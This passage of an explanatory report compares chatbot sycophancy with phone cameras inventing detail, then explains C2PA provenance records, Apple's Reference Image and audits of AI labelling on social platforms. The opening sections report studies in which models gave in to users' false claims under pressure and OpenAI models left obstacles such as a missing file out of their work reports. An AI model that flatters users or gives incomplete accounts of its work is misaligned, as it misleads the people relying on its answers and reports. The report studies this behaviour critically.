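Both kinds of training lowered accuracy by about six points on average, so warmth added nothing to the loss in these models. The cold control doesn't fully answer this serious objection, because a cold style might itself improve accuracy. If the data lowered accuracy by four points and the cold style raised it by four, the cold model would match the original, and the warm model's whole loss would look like an effect of warmth.

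But the new results do not show that warmth is harmless either. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the misconception and medical questions, which gives a model less room to soften an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little loss on multiple-choice tests. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could show little decline, because the models gave the non-sycophantic answer less than 7 per cent of the time even before training.

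Some of their other findings point towards warmth itself as a cause. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, with no additional training, lowered its general knowledge score from 73 to 62 per cent, and distribution shift cannot explain that drop. The effect varied by model and task, since the same instruction raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent.

They also built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely. When every response in it was warm, scores for factual knowledge and mathematics mostly did not fall. Scores for honesty under pressure, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when given a reason to, fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the responses were warm only for emotional support and direct, firm or professional elsewhere, the honesty scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The honesty test has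 only 125 items, but all three models did better on it with selective warmth.

Together, the studies suggest that general damage from training can account for much of the loss on plain questions, at least in small models. The larger gap when users state a false belief is better evidence that warmth has an effect, and scores on Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test were too close to the minimum to count against it. Training the same large models on warm, cold and unaltered responses would help separate the effect of warmth from general training damage.

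### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

The problem continued after one update was withdrawn. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another language model played the user, with a prepared character and a plan for applying pressure, and adapted to the replies. In a typical case, a team lead wants a complaint that accuses a colleague of deliberately missing a deadline, but has no evidence of intent. The tested model fails if it gives in because the user insists, but not if it changes its view because the user produces a message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose.

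A separate model judged the transcripts. Sycophancy rates ranged from 26 per cent of conversations for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. About a third of the failures were severe, meaning the favoured claim changed the message of the reply or was its main point. About 94 per cent of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stopped at one exchange would have missed nearly all of them.

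The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these rates do not describe everyday use. The researchers also wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred a version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was one of the eight tested, so its rate of 42 per cent is probably too high relative to the others.

Pulipaka and colleagues also measured coldness, which they define as failing to acknowledge what users shared, misrepresenting it or overriding their choices. They compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the percentage of conversations that failed on each measure.

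| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |

The combined prompt reduced sycophancy without increasing coldness, so the ordinary settings were not at a hard limit, even though less sycophancy comes with more coldness in the last two rows. In the terms used for images, those settings lay above the curve. The researchers tuned the combined prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

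The models probably also had the knowledge to answer properly, since GPT-6 Astra, with the same training, gave in about one-ninth as often when its instructions stressed accuracy. It is unknown how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from approval ratings, because the test measured behaviour and not its cause.

OpenAI reported a related fault in November 2026. In two tests described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions. According to the system card's overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

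A report that doesn't mention a missing file makes the work look better than it is, so the fault fits the pattern of pleasing output replacing faithful output. But nobody has shown that training on user approval caused it. An automatic grader that rewarded reports of finished work could have had the same effect. The new models also use fewer words for demanding tasks, and a model that learns to write shorter reports may leave out awkward details along with less important ones.

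### How far the comparison with cameras goes

In a phone, the sensor data limit what a faithful picture can show. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to sensor data depends on the task. If someone asks for a summary of a contract, the contract is the measurement, and the summary should agree with it. For a coding agent, the measurements are the files it opened and the results of the commands it ran. But if someone asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, there may be no measurement. Unless the model looks up the answer, it relies entirely on its prior, as a phone would if it had to produce a picture of the moon with its lens covered.

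Invented detail is most like a statement that the source does not support, such as a clause that appears in the summary but not in the contract. In sycophantic agreement, the false claim comes from the user. An answer that repeats the claim matches the input but not the world, much as the restored digit 9 matched its measurement although the original was a 4. The missing file in a GPT-6.2 report is an error of omission, like noise removal that wipes a real scratch off a car door.

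Because training on user approval changes the model itself, a chatbot's answer has no earlier version to save, unlike a photo that a phone has enhanced. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o for everyone, but a user who had received a flattering reply could not look up what the older model would have written.

As a partial substitute, users can ask the same question in a new conversation without stating a view. Ibrahim and colleagues made this comparison by testing questions with and without a false belief. If the two answers differ, the stated belief probably influenced the first, but answers that agree may still both be wrong. The chatbot's memory can also carry the user's opinion into the new conversation, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. With a coding agent, the user may be able to inspect the files and the record of commands, which is closer to having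 the original photograph.

Unlike zoom software, a sycophantic model often has the right answer available, as the effect of the accuracy prompt suggests. If the sensor did not record whether a letter was an "i" or an "l", no instruction to the zoom software can recover it. The theorems about accuracy and realism concern information that the measurement has lost, so they do not explain sycophancy. A chatbot can also express doubt without spoiling its output, for example by writing that a sign reads either "mail" or "mall", whereas a picture can only blur the letter.

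Warmth also has value of its own in conversation. Someone who has just described a humiliation may need sympathy as well as a correction, and a reply can contain both. A kind sentence need not change any fact in the answer, unlike extra contrast in a photograph, which pleases the viewer by changing the record.

A camera's prior does not depend on the photographer's opinions, so craters on the sun looked wrong to everyone who saw them. Users are less likely to notice a sycophantic error, because it agrees with an opinion they have just expressed. They already believe it, so they are less likely than almost anyone else to check it.

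## How provenance records work: C2PA and Apple Reference Image

If an enhanced photograph includes a provenance record, the recipient can learn more about how a device captured the picture and what software did to it afterwards. The record is signed and attached to the image file. Google has built these records into its phones since the Pixel 10, using the open standard C2PA. In September 2026 Apple introduced a different system, which keeps a second picture developed from signed sensor data.

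### Assertions, claims and signatures

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the name of both a group and its standard. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which makes image-verification tools, dates the coalition to 2021 and lists Adobe, Microsoft, Sony, Intel and the BBC among its members. Version 1.3 of the specification covered authorship and let individuals add their own credentials to a record. By version 2.2, the overview in C2PA's *Content Credentials* no longer listed authorship. The current standard focuses on where a file came from, what changed it and whether AI was involved, and leaves personal identity to optional extensions. Products show these records to users as Content Credentials.

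A record starts with assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as the camera model or a description of a crop. To tie the record to one picture, the software adds a hash, a fixed-length number that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. With the widely used SHA-256 formula, the number has 256 binary digits, and changing one pixel changes about half of them. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can realistically make a different picture with the same hash.

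The software then computes a hash of each assertion, collects these hashes in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certification authority issues a certificate that links the public key to its owner.

A forger who wants to hide the use of AI might rewrite the assertion that mentions it. The assertion's hash then no longer matches the one in the claim. The forger can correct the hash in the claim, but then the signature fails, and only the holder of the original signer's private key can make a new one from that signer. The forger can still sign everything again with a different key, which gives a well-formed record from an unknown signer. C2PA guards against this with a trust list, which checking software uses to tell recognised signers from others. A white paper from C2PA (2025) describes a second trust list for the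 services that supply timestamps.

If a photographer later edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one with it. Files used to make another file are called ingredients, and since each may have ingredients of its own, the history can branch like a family tree. The file usually doesn't contain the earlier pictures themselves, so, according to C2PA's explainer, a viewer cannot check an ingredient's hash. The editing program checks the hash when it adds the ingredient and records the result, and later viewers have to rely on that check.

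The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a photograph in a program that does not support C2PA, the record will not include the crop, and the hash will no longer match. If a program that supports C2PA then opens and signs the cropped version, its signer implicitly vouches for the crop too. People can also delete the record.

A valid record shows that a recognised signer made certain statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. According to C2PA's explainer, viewers cannot tell from a file's history alone whether its content is accurate. The standard also does not check the pixels for signs of forgery, and the World Privacy Forum notes that it was not designed to look for evidence of deepfakes.

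### The line between capture and generation

An action listed in a record can include a field called digitalSourceType, which holds a code for how the content was made. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the list of codes. Four of the codes matter most for phone pictures.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera recorded the content from life | A single exposure |
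| computationalCapture | Software merged several frames taken from life, without generative AI | A burst merged to reduce noise |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI changed or added content | A photograph with an object painted in |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI made the content | A picture made from a written prompt |

The codes treat ordinary processing as part of photography, so a merged burst still counts as a capture. A network that fills gaps with detail predicted from its training data is harder to classify. It may be small, and its maker may say it enhances detail, but it can still turn "mail" into "mall". The company that writes the camera software chooses the code. If it considers its network non-generative, the record will label an invented letter as part of a computational capture, and the signature will still be valid.

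Samsung's moon processing shows why that choice matters. Merging the burst is clearly computational capture, and Samsung could argue that its detail enhancement engine only refines the result. But the craters that appeared on the plain grey square suggest that the engine sometimes generates content.

The codes also do not measure how much changed. A model that sharpens foliage can lead to the same code as one that replaces a face.

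### Records and watermarks

SynthID, Google's watermark for AI content, is a faint pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but a detector can find. A provenance record can hold detailed statements, but it is separate from the pixels, so people can remove it without changing the picture. The watermark stays when someone removes the record, and it is designed to survive some compression and cropping.

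However, a watermark holds much less information. A detector judges statistically whether the pattern is present, whereas a hash check is exact. A positive result indicates that a tool using SynthID made or edited the picture, but does not show what the picture looked like before. A negative result means little, because many AI tools do not add the mark.

The two methods can work together. C2PA lets a watermark point to an online copy of the record, so software can find the record after someone has removed it from the file. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Google's account of its Pixel 10 system, Lynch and Hanna (2025) also present the SynthID watermark as a complement to signed records. Apple has chosen the same watermark, though it built its own system for verifying photographs. In its iPhone 18 Pro announcement, Apple (2026) said a software update later that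 year would add SynthID to most edited images, depending on the edits.

### One zoomed photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a distant shop sign at 60x zoom on a Pixel 10 Pro, and Pro Res Zoom runs its diffusion model on it. The phone prepares to sign the file before the photographer presses the shutter. Its Titan M2 security chip generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. The phone then asks Google's certification authority for a certificate and sends hardware-backed evidence that the phone is genuine and started up securely, that the app is the real Pixel Camera, and that the private key is inside the chip. The evidence also shows how recently the phone received security updates. If the evidence is in order, the authority issues the certificate.

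When the photographer presses the shutter, the phone captures the sign and processes the picture, using the diffusion model to add fine texture. Pixel Camera attaches its record to the JPEG, the compressed file this processing produces, so the hash covers the enhanced picture, not the sensor data. The app writes the assertions, including a description of the capture mode, and the key in the Titan M2 signs the claim. A secure clock that relies on the phone's main processor, the Tensor G5, provides the timestamp.

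Someone who receives the file can open it in Google Photos and look in the "About" panel. If the record is valid, the panel shows that the picture came from Pixel Camera and that nobody has changed it since the phone signed it. It should also show that AI was involved, because Android Authority reported that the phone records this for Pro Res Zoom. If the photographer brightened the picture in Google Photos, the app will have added that edit to the record.

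The viewer cannot learn which letters the model drew or what the sign looked like before. The saved original stays with the photographer unless the photographer sends it. Because Pixel Camera attaches a record to every JPEG it takes, an original in that format should have one. If the enhanced file also listed the original as an ingredient, an insurer could ask for the original and compare its hash with the stored one. Lynch and Hanna do not mention such a link in their account.

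Pixel Camera has reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's Conformance Program defined when the phone came out. The rating covers how well the signing process is protected, not whether the zoom reproduced the letters correctly. Lynch and Hanna also acknowledge that any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current security patches. An attacker who took control of Android might be able to pass a forged picture to the camera app and get a valid signature for it, because the Titan M2 protects the key from theft but cannot independently check the pixels.

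### Why Google signs ordinary photographs

Google also attaches records to pictures that AI has not altered. Lynch and Hanna reject limiting records to AI-altered pictures because of the implied truth effect: when only synthetic pictures carry a label, people wrongly conclude that unlabelled ones are free of AI.

Suppose 40 of 100 pictures come from AI, and 30 of those carry a label. Of the 70 unlabelled pictures, 10 come from AI, or one in seven. The original proportion was two in five, so a viewer has reason to trust an unlabelled picture a little more than before, but not to treat it as certainly real. That error gets worse if the people who make deceptive pictures are also the ones who avoid labels.

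Google wants people to distinguish media that has verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't. An ordinary Pixel 10 photograph carries evidence that a camera took it, so people don't have to infer this from the lack of an AI label.

The weakness of this scheme is that most genuine photographs also fall into the group without proof, including nearly everything taken with older cameras. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media that lack credentials, and says it does not intend to create a two-tier system. Google's division is hard to reconcile with that intention unless viewers learn to treat a missing record as no evidence either way.

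Signing every photograph also creates a privacy problem. If a phone used one key for all its pictures, anyone could compare the public keys and connect a photograph posted under the owner's name with one posted anonymously. The Pixel 10 uses each key and certificate for only one image. It does not request certificates through a user account, and Google says that its certification authorities do not log information, such as IP addresses, that could identify the user.

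The single-use keys make it impossible to link two pictures by their signatures, whatever Google does, but the ban on logging is a company policy that outsiders have to take on trust. Neither protection helps if the pictures reveal who took them, for example because they show the same kitchen.

Certificates expire, so a viewer who checks an old picture needs the timestamp to confirm that the phone signed it while its certificate was still valid. Phones normally get a trusted timestamp from a server, which they cannot reach without a connection. The Pixel 10 instead keeps its own clock in a secure environment, separate from the clock that the user can change. It synchronises this clock while online, and the clock keeps running offline for as long as the phone stays switched on.

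### Apple's signed negative

In a technical post of 15 September 2026, Apple (2026) argued that signing the raw sensor values is not enough, because nobody can view them until software has processed them, and that signing the finished picture leaves every earlier step unprotected. Apple Reference Image therefore splits the work into two stages named after film photography. The phone makes a secure digital negative, and a server develops it.

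When the photographer selects Reference mode, the camera sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot alter the pixel data, and it signs the data immediately after capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own signing key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. Apple certifies only the public key.

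This arrangement defeats two attacks. A forger might open the phone and feed false data into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and swap the picture there. Either way, the false data would lack the sensor's signature. Some information, such as the focal length and the boundaries of the digital zoom, comes from outside the sensor, so the phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs it separately. That information cannot change the pixel values.

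Apple establishes the earliest and latest times at which a picture could have been taken. The phone requests a signed time token from Apple's server every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, so it must have signed them after the server issued the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time. If the tokens date from 14:02 and 14:12, the phone took the picture some time in those ten minutes. A phone that is offline from 9:00 to 18:00 can still take reference pictures, but the interval may then be nine hours.

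The negative stays on the phone until the user chooses to develop it. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for processing personal data without giving Apple access to it. According to Gregory, the servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They then do the minimum needed to make the picture viewable. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes passages of Apple's post that list demosaicing, tone mapping and compression among these steps. Apple's signing service signs the result.

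The user gets two pictures. One is the normal photograph, with the phone's usual processing and any later edits. The other is the reference image, which nobody can alter without breaking the signature. The Photos app can show them side by side. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user restores it.

Apple can also withdraw its approval from one picture or from every picture a particular sensor took. It keeps a private record of which sensor produced which picture, and sends lists of revoked pictures to users' devices. The devices check these lists themselves, so the check does not reveal to Apple which picture someone is looking at.

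### Where Reference Image is available

Photographers have to turn on Reference mode before they take a picture, and then develop the negative. The mode therefore can't help anyone check for alterations in the many photographs that turn out to matter only later, such as a holiday snapshot with an accident in the background, even though default software alters those pictures automatically.

The feature also works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* lists the telephoto camera and digital zoom of up to 40x separately, so the feature excludes many strongly zoomed pictures, for which a reference would be most useful. A photographer can still crop a picture from the main camera, but the signed data will hold fewer pixels of the distant sign than a telephoto picture would.

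Availability also varied by region at launch. Apple said the feature would not be available in China because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not capture reference images, though people there could develop and view them on devices with the new operating systems. Apple gave no reason for the European restriction.

### Reading a statement and seeing a difference

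The table compares the two phones' systems as their makers describe them.

| | Pixel 10 Pro with C2PA | iPhone 18 Pro with Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Automatic for every JPEG | The photographer selects it |
| Time of signing | After processing | Before processing, and again after development |
| Evidence of time | A timestamp from the phone's secure clock | A lower and an upper limit from Apple's server |
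| What the viewer gets | A description of how the picture was made | A second picture to compare with the first |

The last row matters most for invented detail. Suppose both phones turned a sign's "mail" into "mall". The Pixel's record would show that AI had worked on the picture, but not whether it had altered a letter or only the brickwork. With a reference image, the viewer could see a smudge in the spot where the finished picture has a clean "l". The smudge might not reveal the right word, but it would show that the camera had not recorded the letter.

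In the earlier notation, y = f(x) + e, a reference image gives the viewer something close to the measurement y, but not the scene x. Anyone can then check by eye whether the finished picture agrees with the reference image, which is roughly the sensor standard of faithfulness.

Even a reference image involves some interpretation, because it has gone through demosaicing and tone mapping. Apple says experts can examine the software that does this work, but examining Apple's cloud system takes considerable skill. To study the system's privacy, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer the part that runs on mobile devices and open up interfaces that Apple had not made public. They did this before Reference Image appeared, so their work does not test how photographs are developed. Most viewers will have to trust other experts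 to examine that software.

Unlike a reference image, a C2PA record can name the program that made a change and describe a picture that never came from a camera. It could also partly show the difference, because the standard lets companies add their own assertions. A phone maker could sign and store the mask of doubtful regions that Punnappurath and colleagues propose, or the small network that Masud and colleagues use to rebuild the earlier version. Viewers would then have both the record's statement of what was done and something to compare, even for a zoomed picture.

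A reference image can reveal detail that a phone added, but neither it nor a C2PA record can prove that the scene in front of the lens was genuine. In the moon test, if the phone added craters to the blurred disc on the monitor, a reference image would show the smooth disc, and the fault would be obvious without reconstructing the experiment. If the monitor had instead displayed a sharp, computer-generated moon, the sensor would have recorded its craters faithfully. The reference image would then match the finished picture, and a C2PA record would correctly list a camera as the source.

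### Apple's case against C2PA

Apple criticises systems based on C2PA for several reasons. These systems attach information after capture, so an attack anywhere in the chain of edits can corrupt the record without the viewer noticing. They may tie a photograph to a public identity, which could endanger someone working in a conflict zone. Earlier systems have also taken the time from the phone's general operating system, which an attacker might control.

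The first criticism applies to the Pixel 10, which signs the picture only after processing. Lynch and Hanna themselves describe the dependence on the app and operating system. Long chains of edits add to the risk, since a viewer has to trust every program that signed along the way. With a reference image, however many programs have altered the finished picture, the viewer only needs to compare it with one signed version.

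Apple's other two criticisms fit the Pixel 10 poorly. Google's single-use certificates stop people from linking photographs by their keys, and the core C2PA standard does not require a creator's identity. The Pixel's timestamp comes from a secure clock isolated from Android. Apple's criticisms hold for some C2PA products, but Google had addressed these two a year before Apple published them.

Dave Sanford, a reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, asked why Apple had not used C2PA for the whole system, since an open standard would let other companies' products work with it. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, had praised the technical post without addressing this question. Sanford's objection has merit, because C2PA specifies how to store and sign information and does not forbid signing at the sensor. Google is already working with the coalition on assurance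 levels that reach deeper into the hardware. But a standard alone does not put a signing key into a sensor. Apple designs its own sensors, security chip and servers, so it could build the whole chain without waiting for other companies to agree. The drawback is that the photographs depend on one company's system. Apple's announcement mentioned software interfaces for viewing reference images only on iOS, iPadOS and macOS.

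Sam Gregory has worked for more than a decade with WITNESS, a human rights organisation that uses video, on tools for proving that footage is real. He also helped C2PA study the harms its standard might cause, and Apple briefed him before the launch of Reference Image. Gregory calls Reference Image "a serious piece of engineering" and praises it for signing at the sensor, for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity, and for allowing Apple to respond when something goes wrong. He approves of these choices because they address problems that people documenting abuses have faced for years. He also credits Google with pioneering work on the Pixel, and sees neither system as simply right or wrong.

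### Trust in a single company

Another of Schneier's readers observed that Apple now vouches for the picture in place of the photographer or a news organisation. Apple's reply is, in effect, that this protects the photographer. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature identifies no one. Schneier wrote that the system can also verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but a reader, Chris Boyle, corrected this by quoting the promise in the design post that outsiders cannot determine whether two reference images share a device.

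The promise of anonymity applies only after development. A reader of the blog quoted a warning from Apple's support pages that an undeveloped Reference mode photograph may reveal the phone's serial number, and the full frame even if the photographer zoomed in. A photographer who wants to stay anonymous therefore has to send the negative through Apple's servers before sharing the photograph. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit complained about this dependence on Apple's cloud.

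One of Schneier's readers contrasted a whistleblower, who needs to prove a photograph is genuine without linking it to its source, with a photographer who wants to prove ownership. Apple's common signature suits the whistleblower, while C2PA's optional identity extensions are better for the photographer.

A reader worried that someone could compromise a journalist's phone to make Apple invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple needs some power to revoke approval, because otherwise a forger who broke into one sensor could keep producing pictures that passed every check. It can also revoke single pictures, which would let it spare the journalist's earlier work if it could tell the genuine pictures from the forged ones. But outsiders would find it hard to judge whether Apple had good evidence for revoking a picture.

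Gregory explains that part of that evidence comes from a secret AI model, which Apple runs on the raw data to check for the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. If a camera's pictures drift too far from the expected characteristics, Apple can revoke all of them. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible, since forgers could practise against a published model. Using the model means that an otherwise exact check also relies on a statistical judgement. If the model wrongly rejected one sensor in a million, and 50 million people used the feature, 50 of them would lose every reference image they had taken.

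### A photograph of a screen

The developers quoted by InfoQ also objected that a forger can photograph a screen, a problem no signature can fully solve. Reference Image would sign the result because light did reach the sensor, and C2PA would have the same difficulty. A genuine photograph of a forged passport would also have a valid signature, so the developers doubted that verifying people's identity is a suitable use.

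A photo of a screen can sometimes be detected by the traces the screen leaves, such as a regular pattern where its pixels interfere with the camera's. Specialist apps for recording evidence have looked for such traces for some time. Gregory notes that Apple's technical post does not specify whether its fraud analysis also checks for them. Any such check could only give a probability, and better screens would make it less reliable.

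The time limits help a little against forgery. If the upper limit falls ten minutes after an explosion, a forger had only those ten minutes to hear of the event, make a false picture and photograph it. That would once have been difficult, but an image generator can now make the picture in seconds. The limits are more useful against old pictures passed off as new, unless someone rephotographed the old picture on a screen.

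## Audits of provenance records in everyday use

A provenance record helps a viewer only if it is still in the file and an app displays it. In the earlier example, a shop sign was photographed at 60x zoom on a Pixel 10 Pro, and the picture's record notes the use of AI. The photographer might text the picture to a friend and post it on a social platform, where strangers could find it in a search. Journalists and researchers have tested most of these steps since 2025, though usually with pictures and videos generated entirely by AI.

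### How many pictures carry a record

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to write C2PA records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing programs and some image generators also write them, and the Pixel 10 adds one to every JPEG, but few pictures online have one. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives a running count of records in images collected from websites. By July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent, had one. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and most of the others were on news sites.

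The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of which makes cameras or phones. Some of these pictures may still have begun as signed photographs, because an Adobe signature can be added after a camera's. In one image the hash no longer matched, which typically happens when the network that delivers a site's pictures recompresses them.

Records are more common among pictures that people choose to check. Uravation, a Japanese company that offers AI training, runs a free tool for judging whether a picture came from AI. According to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026), users made 31,734 checks between 16 September and 1 November 2026, and 5.8 per cent of the images had a C2PA record. The tool scores each picture on its appearance, and treats a score of 70 or more as a high probability that the picture came from AI. Only 39.9 per cent of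 the pictures whose records showed generative AI scored that high. A user who relied on the score alone would have had no strong warning about the other 60 per cent.

Many AI tools add no provenance record to their output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, made at least two pictures with each of 50 widely used image systems. Nineteen systems marked their output in a machine-readable way, and five of those used C2PA. Only four automatically put a visible label on the picture, while another five left it to the user or added it only in the free version. Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models marked their output, but the marks often disappeared when other companies built apps on the same models. The study predates the European marking rules that took effect in August 2026, so the share of systems that mark their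 output may have risen since.

### A photograph in Google Messages

In September 2026 Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, began to display C2PA records for photos, videos and audio. According to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026), the recipient views a record by pressing and holding the message, tapping Info and scrolling down to a section headed "How this was made". This section can show that a camera or microphone captured the file, or that someone edited it with AI or non-AI tools. If the record includes an edit but does not specify the kind, the screen reads "may have been edited by AI tools". The web version of Messages does not have the feature.

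The friend therefore has to take three actions to see the record, and a sharp "mall" on a shop sign gives no reason to take them. Most recipients don't learn of the enhancement, even though the record has survived and the app can read it.

Google Photos has a similar section, and Google's help page explains the wording in more detail. A default Pixel 10 photograph is labelled "Media captured with a camera". The notice "Edited with AI tools" appears after someone uses generative AI in Google Photos to create new pixels, for example with Magic Eraser. Cropping and rotating count as non-AI edits. Pro Res Zoom also creates new pixels, but it does so inside the camera app, before there is a finished file to edit, and the help page gives no wording for that case. "Media captured with a camera" would be true of the shop sign photograph, but without a further notice it would not show that some of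 the pixels were generated.

If "How this was made" does not appear, Messages has no compatible record to show. The camera may never have written one, another app may have removed it, or it may be in a form the viewing app cannot read. Google Photos, for example, supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard and does not read records stored online, even if a watermark points to them.

### What a missing record means

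Sood warns that a file without a provenance record may still be edited or synthetic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) likewise describes the origin of such a file as unresolved. At present, a missing record is weak evidence of whether a picture came from AI. As a rough example, suppose half of all pictures come from AI, and that 10 per cent of the AI pictures and 1 per cent of the camera pictures still have a record when they reach a viewer. A picture without one then has a 48 per cent chance of coming from AI, compared with 50 per cent before checking.

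A missing record would mean more if most cameras produced pictures with one. If 95 per cent of camera pictures kept their records and nothing else changed, a picture without a record would have a 95 per cent chance of coming from AI. Viewers would then have good reason to suspect any picture without a record, including genuine photographs. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, raise this danger and call for research and public education so that people do not dismiss authentic pictures for lack of a record.

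### What platforms do with an upload

A platform can read a provenance record, show viewers a label based on it, or keep the record in the file for others to inspect, and it may do one without the others. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

In October 2025 the Washington Post made one video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that none kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any notice. Viewers had to open the video's description to see it, and its wording ("Altered or synthetic content") did not mention AI.

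Indicator tested far more files in an audit published the same month. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. In its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms except Instagram had improved.

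Much of the remaining failure came from mismatched formats. According to IPTC's analysis of the March results, OpenAI and Google put the code for AI content inside a C2PA record, while Meta put the same code in ordinary, unsigned metadata. LinkedIn apparently read only C2PA records, so it missed only Meta's content. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA, so it missed only Google's content. Each platform recognised two of the three generators, which is probably why both labelled 67 per cent. IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places.

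The most recent test, from September 2026, covers more generators but fewer files. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the resulting 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well, then checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent.

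| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Two of the 17 files came from a tool called Luma and had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Without them the rate is 34 of 52, or 65 per cent, so missing signals explain little of the shortfall. X and TikTok both failed to label an Adobe image that carried a valid C2PA record, and TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files. Gemini's were the only files that every platform labelled.

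Instagram's rise from last place to first is too large to be explained by chance, but the two tests used different files. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. Either Instagram had begun to read more kinds of signal, or the generators had begun to add signals it could already read. Viewers apparently had to open the post's description to see six of Instagram's 14 labels.

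YouTube, by contrast, seems to have become worse at labelling OpenAI's videos. It labelled all of them in March, according to IPTC, but missed the only one in the September test. One file is too few to establish a decline, but it does show that a platform can fail after passing an earlier test.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detection tools could still find. TikTok, which joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, as both metadata and a C2PA record. Someone who saves a picture from another platform and sends it on often passes on a file with no readable history, even if the post had a label. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete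 record.

If platforms treat the shop sign the same way, its record will probably not survive posting. Whether viewers see a label depends on the platform and on which code the phone wrote. YouTube's condition for video is stricter. According to its help page, a C2PA record triggers the AI disclosure when it indicates that the entire video is AI-made, which a zoomed recording is not. YouTube can also label footage with a suitable record "Captured with a camera", which PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes as confirming that nobody has altered the picture or sound. Enhanced footage therefore fits neither label well.

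### Posts that people find by searching

In upload tests, the tester knows where each file came from. Researchers who study what people see on platforms first have to decide which posts come from AI, usually from the posts alone.

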